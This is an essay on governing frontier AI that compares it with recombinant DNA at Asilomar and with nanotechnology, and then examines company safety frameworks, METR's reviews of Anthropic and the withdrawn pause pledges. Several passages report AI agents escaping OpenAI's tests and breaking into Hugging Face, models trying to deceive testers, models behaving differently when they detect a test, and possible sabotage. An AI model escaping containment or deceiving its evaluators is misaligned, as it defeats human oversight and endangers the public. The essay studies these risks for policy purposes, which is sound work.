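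Biologists soon found an enzyme that cut DNA in a way that let pieces from different sources stick together. After a talk about it in June 1973, an audience member called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. Scientists protested, but all observed the pause, according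 to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Matching containment to the estimated hazard

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether recombinant DNA experiments should resume. They faced an early form of the evidence dilemma, because the experiments they feared were the ones that could show whether the fear was justified.

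Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed to let most recombinant DNA research go ahead, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The table is based on Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
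| **Low** | Joining DNA from species that do not normally swap genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates spray |
| **Moderate** | Putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| **High** | Work that could create a severe danger to people or ecosystems | Air locks, showers, treated waste, bacteria that researchers have rigorously tested |

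A few experiments remained off limits, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product was also off limits.

The meeting's most original idea was to use weakened bacteria. The biologist Sydney Brenner urged his colleagues to design microbes that would die if they escaped. NIH later defined three levels of this protection. At the second, only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. At the third, researchers also had to check this survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

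Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Watson now wanted the pause to end without such broad restrictions, and Cohen objected to approving a text whose wording he had not seen. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. NIH (1976) released full guidelines on 23 June 1976 and announced that they would bind its own laboratories and all its grant recipients.

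Judith Johnson's 1982 briefing for the US Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, traces how the rules loosened. A revision in December 1978 eased them and set up a public procedure for further changes. NIH also added 14 people to the committee, six of whom were not biologists. In 1980, NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that about 80% of studies used, and in 1981 it exempted work with that strain. Two scientists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that still bound institutions with NIH funding.

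The best evidence that the early estimates of danger were too high comes from the years after 1981, when most researchers worked without strict containment and still caused no epidemic. That made it hard to argue that ordinary experiments had been very dangerous, whereas a clean record under strict containment might have been due to the containment. The mistake did fairly little harm, since the pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, although many laboratories then spent years working under rules they did not need. Scientists were slow to correct it. At Asilomar, two British scientists had already presented evidence that E. coli K-12 rarely passes genes to other gut bacteria, but specialists did not dismiss the fear that it could become a serious pathogen until a meeting in 1977.

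### A model of restraint, or a way to keep control?

Admirers say the scientists put public safety ahead of their careers. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, they calmed public fears and gave researchers a common set of rules. Twenty years later, in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) described the conference as the start of an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. They had helped organize it, so their praise is not independent evidence.

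Critics reply that the organizers made the problem manageable by excluding most of it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg and about 80 others debated the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering until midnight, in a session on its political and social implications. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that by 1973 scientists and the public were widely discussing whether biologists would soon engineer human beings. But the 1975 statement is almost entirely about laboratory safety and mentions neither human genetic engineering nor biological weapons.

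Berg also chose a narrow group of participants, nearly all molecular biologists. The 16 journalists who attended had to promise to publish nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, a campaigning group that included bacterial geneticists, sent an open letter saying that scientists should not make these decisions without the public. The participants never formally discussed the letter. On the last evening, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulation. Fredrickson recalls that this made them more determined to unite and show the world that scientists could finish what they had begun.

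Both readings could be true, since biologists could sincerely fear an accident and also want to keep politicians out of their laboratories. A narrower agenda probably helped them reach agreement in less than four days, but it left the other questions for others to raise.

On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology should do recombinant DNA research in his city. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a citizens' review board then met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, questioned scientists from both universities and staged debates between supporters of rival safety rules. The city council had threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. In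 February 1977, the council passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring a local biohazards committee and regular inspections.

Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* credits public participation with building the necessary trust, and argues that scientists' self-regulation was only a small part of a much longer negotiation. The city's success is weak evidence that this trust mattered, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway. It is better evidence that strict local rules need not drive an industry away.

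Congress never passed a national law, although members introduced bills ranging from licensing laboratories to stopping the research until someone had assessed the risk. Private companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, but most did.

### Nanotechnology: from "gray goo" to fine particles

The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If they got out of control, they might turn everything on Earth into more assemblers, a scenario that became known as "gray goo".

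The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers could not work because their fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat for the space in which a chemical reaction happens, and the atoms they handled would stick to them. In 1989, two IBM researchers took 22 hours to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor*, an essay by a writer who studied nanotechnology at university, concludes that Smalley was largely right. The products that succeeded came from chemistry, in which molecules arrange themselves under the right conditions.

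Researchers' attention moved from assemblers to ordinary particles. Cutting a one-centimetre cube into cubes 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across increases the total surface area from 6 square centimetres to 60 square metres. Substances react at their surfaces, so one that is harmless as a lump may behave differently as a powder this fine. Researchers could test what these particles did to lungs or rivers, which they could not do with imaginary assemblers.

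The US government launched a large national nanotechnology programme in 2000, and the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 committed the programme to involving people outside the field. Federal money paid for social research, including the centre at Arizona State University where David Guston developed anticipatory governance. Scientists, companies, officials and campaigners worked on shared technical standards, and the OECD coordinated some of the work internationally.

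Andrew Maynard co-chaired the US government's working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology. People in the field had seen the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared the same would happen to nanotechnology. They therefore brought in many people who knew little about the technology but could see what it might mean for them. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, Maynard and Sean Dudley argued that this wide involvement laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive. They thought the mistake made with genetically modified crops was being repeated with AI, because the White House was mainly consulting the heads of AI companies and the Senate was mainly hearing from technical experts.

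Nanotechnology's success has other explanations. The most frightening hazard never existed, so nobody had to control it. The technology also changed daily life less visibly than its promoters had forecast. In 2002, a US government agency expected a market worth over $1 trillion by 2015, and in 2004 the National Cancer Institute hoped nanotechnology would help end death and suffering from cancer by the same year. The real successes, such as better screens, smaller computer chips and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, arrived under other names, and people who didn't know they were using nanotechnology were unlikely to protest against it.

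In *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Hilary Sutcliffe is more critical of how nanotechnology was governed. She quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who thought that arguing about nanotechnology as a whole, instead of particular dangers, had probably wasted ten years. Officials usually defined nanomaterials as having features smaller than 100 nanometres, but that limit is a poor guide to harm. Companies took the word "nano" off their packaging because they feared a backlash, although public consultations had found little hostility. When the European Union required the word on cosmetics in 2013, sales apparently did not change.

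Nanotechnology shows that a government can spend money on risks and public involvement without holding a field back, since US federal funding for the programme reached about $45 billion over 25 years. It is much less certain that public involvement caused this success. To find out, researchers would have to compare US nanotechnology with similar technologies or countries where developers consulted few outsiders.

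### Testing the comparison with AI

A lesson from an old case carries over only if the conditions that made it work are present in the new one.

| | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Nanotechnology in the 2000s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | New methods within months, products within years | Products over decades | New leading models every few months |
| **Developers** | University laboratories, most with one public funder | Many universities and companies | A few companies at the front, many close behind |
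| **Rivalry** | Mostly for scientific credit | Mostly commercial | Commercial and military |
| **Physical bottleneck** | Few, since ordinary laboratories could do it | Specialist equipment for some products | Advanced chips and electricity |
| **Copying** | Microbes multiply, but people need skill to use them | Each product needs manufacturing | Almost free once the weights are public |
| **Breadth of use** | Research at first, then medicine and farming | Many materials and devices | Most kinds of mental work |
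| **Acts by itself** | Reproduces but does not plan | No | Can plan and take actions |

Almost two years passed between the 1974 letter and the full guidelines on recombinant DNA, which would be far too slow for AI. But safeguards were in place throughout, first a seven-month pause and then interim rules. Governments can still copy that sequence by adopting rough rules quickly and improving them.

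Relaxing the rules as experience grows is harder to do with AI. Most biologists used the same strain of *E. coli*, so each experiment added to what everyone knew about one organism. Airlines similarly learned from stable aircraft designs, but AI developers keep replacing their models. A regulator could sensibly relax the rules for an old model while keeping them strict for new ones.

**Number and concentration of developers.** Berg could gather most of the leading researchers in one conference centre, and the heads of the leading AI companies are an even smaller group. But an agreement among them would hold only while their companies stayed ahead. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2025) warns that leads are narrowing, even at the frontier, as more countries and private groups acquire emerging technologies.

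NIH could cut off a laboratory's money. AI companies rely mainly on private capital, so no public agency has that power over them. The lesson for AI is to attach safety conditions to something developers need, which today might be chips, government contracts or permission to sell in a large market.

**Commercial and military rivalry.** Molecular biologists could be harsh with one another. In 1971, James Watson listed ways he could force Andrew Lewis, a little-known government virologist, to share hybrid viruses that Lewis wanted to release only to people who accepted safety precautions. Yet when the pause came, rivals lost the same seven months, and few had products or investors. Most would also have had to publish a forbidden experiment to get credit for it, so they had little to gain by cheating. An AI company, however, can profit from an advance it keeps secret. AI rivals might still agree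 to a short, precisely defined pause, but they would need some way to check on one another.

Military rivalry makes that harder. In 1982, the NIH committee decided not to ban the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because an international convention already prohibited them. The Soviet Union had signed the convention but was secretly violating it. An AI agreement that nobody can verify would also be a poor substitute for a safeguard.

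Frontier AI is easier to control than recombinant DNA in one respect, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, while gene splicing needed only ordinary equipment. Nuclear technology is a more useful comparison here. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, but that AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights. Governments can therefore use nuclear-style controls before release, but should not expect them to work afterwards.

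The 10-litre limit from Asilomar also resembles AI rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power, because both treat size as a rough sign of danger. Such a limit is reasonable when people know little, as long as someone revises it when a better measure appears. Nanotechnology's 100-nanometre limit shows what can happen when no one revises it.

**Ease of copying.** Weakened bacteria protected people even if a careless researcher spilled them, because the safety was built into the organism. Open-weight AI models have no equivalent, since anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Developers can still apply the principle as a test before release. If a developer cannot show that a safeguard will last once strangers have the model, it should keep the model on its own servers, where it can add other barriers.

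**Breadth of use.** The Asilomar scientists could sort experiments by organism because they were all doing similar work. Their categories were less helpful when companies began making medicines and wanted to release modified organisms outdoors. The NIH committee's role could change, though. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that in 1983 a working group recommended that the committee help oversee the first transfers of genes into people. A standing body that can take on new questions is also a good idea for AI. But AI is now used in hospitals, banks, schools and armies, and no single committee could know enough about all of them, so existing regulators would have to do much of the oversight.

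Unlike microbes, AI systems can act deliberately to escape containment. A microbe can escape through a gap by chance, but the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 looked for one. Matching containment to the estimated hazard still makes sense for AI, but the hazard now includes the chance that the system will defeat the containment or behave differently because it detects the test. Developers should therefore test the barriers before they put a dangerous model behind them, and assume that the model may be better at finding gaps than the people who built the barriers.

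### Choosing an analogy to fit a conclusion

People can usually find a historical case for the policy they already prefer. Makrehchi compares AI with three earlier developments, and each points to different measures. If AI is like nuclear technology, governments need audits, incident reports and export controls. If it is like the Industrial Revolution, they need to provide retraining, insure workers against falling wages and increase competition. If it is the next stage of computing, they should expect a few dominant producers, many users and an active open-source movement. He thinks all three comparisons are partly right. That is plausible, but it does not help a government choose between these measures if it can afford only some of them.

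Even a single case, such as nuclear secrecy, can support opposite conclusions. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology describes how the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing research on fission. Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from an American journal and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible. After the war, the United States classified whole fields of nuclear knowledge, but the Soviet Union soon had a bomb, partly thanks to spies. The essay concludes that excessive secrecy arguably sped up the arms race. An advocate of strict controls can answer that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though controls on materials probably explain that better than secrecy does.

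The most prominent official use of such history comes from California. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked three leading academics and policy experts for advice on governing AI. The result was the work of Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which draws on three main cases:

- **The internet.** Its designers built the early network for a small group of people who trusted one another. Researchers warned about security in the 1970s, but by the time the network was open to everyone, its weaknesses were very hard to remove. The lesson is to build in safety early.
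- **Tobacco.** Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Cigarette companies confirmed the danger in private and cast doubt on it in public, and the first US warning label was a single mild sentence. A legal settlement in 1998 cost them at least $200 billion over the next 25 years. The lesson is to make companies disclose what they know and have outsiders check it.
- **Energy.** In 1968, a study for the American oil industry linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Oil companies went on to model global warming quite accurately while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The lesson is that independent experts should assess risks, and that governments should treat good simulations as evidence before the harm arrives.

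The report also describes three kinds of rules that worked without ruining an industry: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belt requirements. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but a 1984 poll still found that 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that there will not be decades for such a debate over AI. They do not accuse AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies, and they note other ways AI differs from the earlier cases: it crosses borders easily, individuals cannot opt out of its wider effects, and AI models have sometimes tried to deceive the people testing them.

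Their choice of cases is less balanced than their caveats, because they deliberately looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which makes early action look wise. The first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* had the same problem because it left out false alarms. The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme would have been a useful addition, as would recombinant DNA, where scientists overestimated the danger and then corrected themselves.

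Accurate accounts of the 1988 internet worm can draw different lessons from it, depending on whether they focus on the weaknesses that remained or on the recovery. In Bommasani and colleagues' account, the worm revealed weaknesses that experts had known about for years and that governments then failed to fix. It also fits Wildavsky's case for resilience, because people repaired the damage and learned from it.

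Analysts can guard against cherry-picking by deciding which features matter before they choose a case. Somebody who thinks secrecy between rivals is the main problem in AI should look for technologies developed by secretive rivals, and accept whatever happened in those cases. Analysts can also include at least one case that supports the opposite conclusion.

It also helps to ask how much harm a policy would do if the analogy behind it were wrong. The California report recommends that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders test their models, that the law protect whistleblowers and that accident reports be collected. These measures will do fairly little harm if AI proves as manageable as recombinant DNA, and they will be very valuable if its developers behave as tobacco companies did. A long pause would do far more harm if the comparison behind it is mistaken,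 so its supporters need evidence about AI itself.

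## Have AI companies' safety frameworks taken up these lessons?

Some of the information that the California report recommends developers disclose already appears in AI companies' safety frameworks. These policies state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months.

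### How a framework works

A safety framework consists largely of if-then commitments, in which the company promises specific safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a set threshold. Anthropic, for example, promised stricter safeguards for any model that could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. These safeguards included filters to block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Such a commitment does not depend on a forecast, and in this it resembles the signposts in London's flood plan.

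OpenAI calls its thresholds "High" and "Critical". Under the version of its framework published in April 2025, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and has tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits all three companies with early-warning tests, monitoring after release and named bodies that make the decisions.

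These commitments have produced safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that its rules led it to build more accurate filters, which it switched on in May 2025, and that some other companies now use similar ones. The thresholds worked less well. Models soon passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled whether the risk was high, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

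Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets four thresholds. For each, the policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should be able to show.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon** | Keep protections at least as strong as those of 2025 | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
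| **Replacing the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind** | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same for well-funded teams |
| **Acting against human intentions where people rely heavily on AI** | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how staff monitor them | The models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
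| **Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research** | Record and analyse all critical development work, attempt ambitious security research, and submit risk reports to outside review | Hostile states, the company's own staff (including its chief executive) and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic will consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

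### Compared with older industries

| | Older hazardous industries | AI companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk tolerance** | The US nuclear regulator's goal is a calculated core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Companies choose their own limits and mostly describe them in words |
| **Independent checking** | A regulator can refuse a licence or ground an aircraft | Companies invite reviewers and can withhold evidence |
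| **Margin for error** | A plant or aircraft must survive specified failures | Early-warning tests, and extra safeguards when results are unclear |
| **Incident reporting** | Deadlines and a shared scale of severity | Periodic reports, with some new legal duties |
| **Planning for failure** | Containment buildings, emergency drills, standing response bodies | Little that companies have agreed with one another |

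In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A reader cannot tell whether the company thought the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. Anthropic could answer that a number would suggest more knowledge than anybody has, and the poor record of reactor estimates supports this. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve a risk report only when it relies heavily on the argument that other developers would impose much of the risk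 anyway.

Companies can lose their margin for error without noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the 186-page document, explains that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning models now score close to the maximum. A saturated test can't show how much more capable the next model is. Companies can restore some of the margin by adding safeguards when a test is inconclusive, or by setting a threshold that is met when they expect faster progress, even if they haven't yet observed it.

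The same guide reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Once the company noticed the gap, it revised its view of the risk over that period. Airlines became safer partly through admissions like this. But Anthropic publishes its risk reports only every three to six months, whereas the International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy internally and anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

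### Safety cases

Anthropic's policy now calls for a "strong argument" that the danger is under control, rather than listing exact tests and safeguards for future models. Engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case. It starts with a claim, such as "this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The smaller claims might be that the filters stop dangerous requests, users cannot get round them, and thieves cannot steal the model. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

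Safety cases suit a new technology because the developer has to explain its reasoning, and a critic can attack any step. But an argument with many steps is easy to overrate. If a case depends on five claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases do not aim to map every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They want developers to do that work first and use the results in the safety case.

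The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the danger. The people who prepared this one assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm that belief. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" to encourage their writers to look for danger.

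Anthropic's early risk reports had a milder version of this problem. In the first, from February 2026, the company argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), the evaluation organization, reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with leading or imprecise questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. A company that reaches a correct conclusion by a weak argument may use the same argument when the conclusion is wrong.

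### The pledge to stop

Anthropic's first policy included a promise that seems in line with Morone and Woodhouse's thinking. As quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic had changed smaller commitments before. In 2023, it said it would define each safety level before it reached the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released its first model with the third level of protection without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level. Anthropic had not published the detailed warning tests included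 in the original promise.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the larger change in 2026: its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others that the danger was real, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND study that judged it currently impossible to protect model weights to the highest standard, which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made little sense to promise to stop alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

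The argument about competitors is the most serious one. Suppose that a careful company's rivals create a 5% risk of catastrophe and the company adds one percentage point. If it stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 6% to 5%. But if less careful companies then set the pace of development, and the world loses the careful company's safety research, the rivals' risk might rise to 7%, and stopping would have made everyone less safe. Nobody has measured how much the rivals' risk would rise, so the argument may be right or wrong for any particular company. Every developer that considers itself more careful than the others can also make it.

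Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Because several companies are close in capability, clear evidence of a large lead will be hard to find.

Anthropic's other defence is that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". That is reasonable for AI, since the models of September 2023 were mostly chatbots and those of 2026 can carry out long tasks alone. London's flood planners revise their plan too, but when the evidence changed, they kept their limit on barrier closures and tightened a deadline. Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew its promise before its models reached the levels at which keeping it would have been most burdensome. GovAI's *Anthropic's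 RSP v3.0* notes that the frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a company's freedom to revise its own policy may matter less in future.

### METR's investigation

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had crossed the research threshold. It had already invited METR to examine the question. METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October, and they published their conclusions on 5 November.

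METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists the main evidence:

- Since October 2025, the models' combined scores on many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8.
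- The computing power used for training had not grown faster than before, so it could not explain the change.
- Staff said in surveys and interviews that AI had made them far more productive, though METR found such answers hard to interpret.
- METR saw no clear obstacle that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times as more data arrived.

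80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although Anthropic said they had not. The threshold is a doubling, and estimates range from well below two to well above it, so the data alone could not settle the dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

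Anthropic had told investors earlier that week that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It counts in the framework's favour that the company acted on an expectation instead of waiting for proof, because governments facing the evidence dilemma often fail to do this. But the amendment left open whether the August report had been wrong. Meeting the threshold also triggers only the measures in the last row of the table of thresholds. These do not require Anthropic to stop or slow down, and it can carry out most of them while it continues to build new models.

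Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. He may well be right. However, he is also the company's responsible scaling officer, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, and the evidence was commercially valuable, so the public has only his word and METR's that the redactions struck a fair balance. CERN's safety case improved because critics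 could read the whole argument. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should demand the full report, which would let more people read it without showing competitors how to speed up.

METR's access has improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

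Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version omits important evidence. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report. After the November announcement, the next heavily redacted report should need outside review. Anthropic could still argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold, because it based the announcement on future models.

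### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

OpenAI had by then shown that a leading company can stop training, at least briefly. In August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it halted training of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September while the company put new safeguards in place. The Astra halt was far shorter than the biologists' pause of the 1970s and too short for a rival to gain much, so it is little evidence that a company would accept a longer one.

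On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that since about the summer, AI had begun to improve much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which led Amodei to fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

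He did not support a pause in 2023, because he thought researchers could learn little from the models then available. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because current models are capable enough for researchers to study how training goes wrong. That answers the objection that nobody knows what to do with the extra time, though lessons from today's models may not hold for much more capable ones.

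The essay proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They might, for example, require proof of a model's good behaviour at set checkpoints, or limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Governments would have to relax competition law to allow some of this.
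3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Any agreement would need either very strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would not be a military disaster.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all welcomed the essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

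Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which subjects the company to monitoring but does not limit how fast it develops AI. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The evaluators could still make a later limit possible, because rivals will not keep to a limit that nobody can verify.

Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies should not design their own supervision. Amodei compared the evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit those officials because the law requires it, under threat of punishment. He expects evaluators without such backing to be outmatched or to look for well-paid jobs at the companies they watch. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also points out that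 Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was not worried enough to delay going public.

METR's work two months later gives some evidence against the charge of capture, because its reviewers publicly disputed a claim in Anthropic's risk report just before the company's share sale. Unlike Arthur Andersen, METR is also not paid by the companies it reviews. But its work supports Karpf's point about power, since METR could see the data only because Anthropic agreed, and it could not publish what Anthropic chose to remove. A law that guaranteed evaluators access and protected their right to publish would meet much of Karpf's objection, whoever first proposed the idea.

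### What happens when prevention fails?

Most commitments in safety frameworks aim to prevent harm. In a March 2026 paper, Mengesha argues that companies have planned far too little for what they and others would do if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers but be unable to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the danger was. Or a cyberattack might disable a biological laboratory's safety systems. Mengesha finds no clear triggers or response plans for such cases in the frameworks. In an emergency, companies, cloud providers and governments would have to discuss their options for the first time, or act without knowing what the others intended.

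Other fields have standing arrangements for this. American agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as energy, keep regular channels open with the companies that run it. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a common vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so that officials in different countries do not have to argue about terms during an accident.

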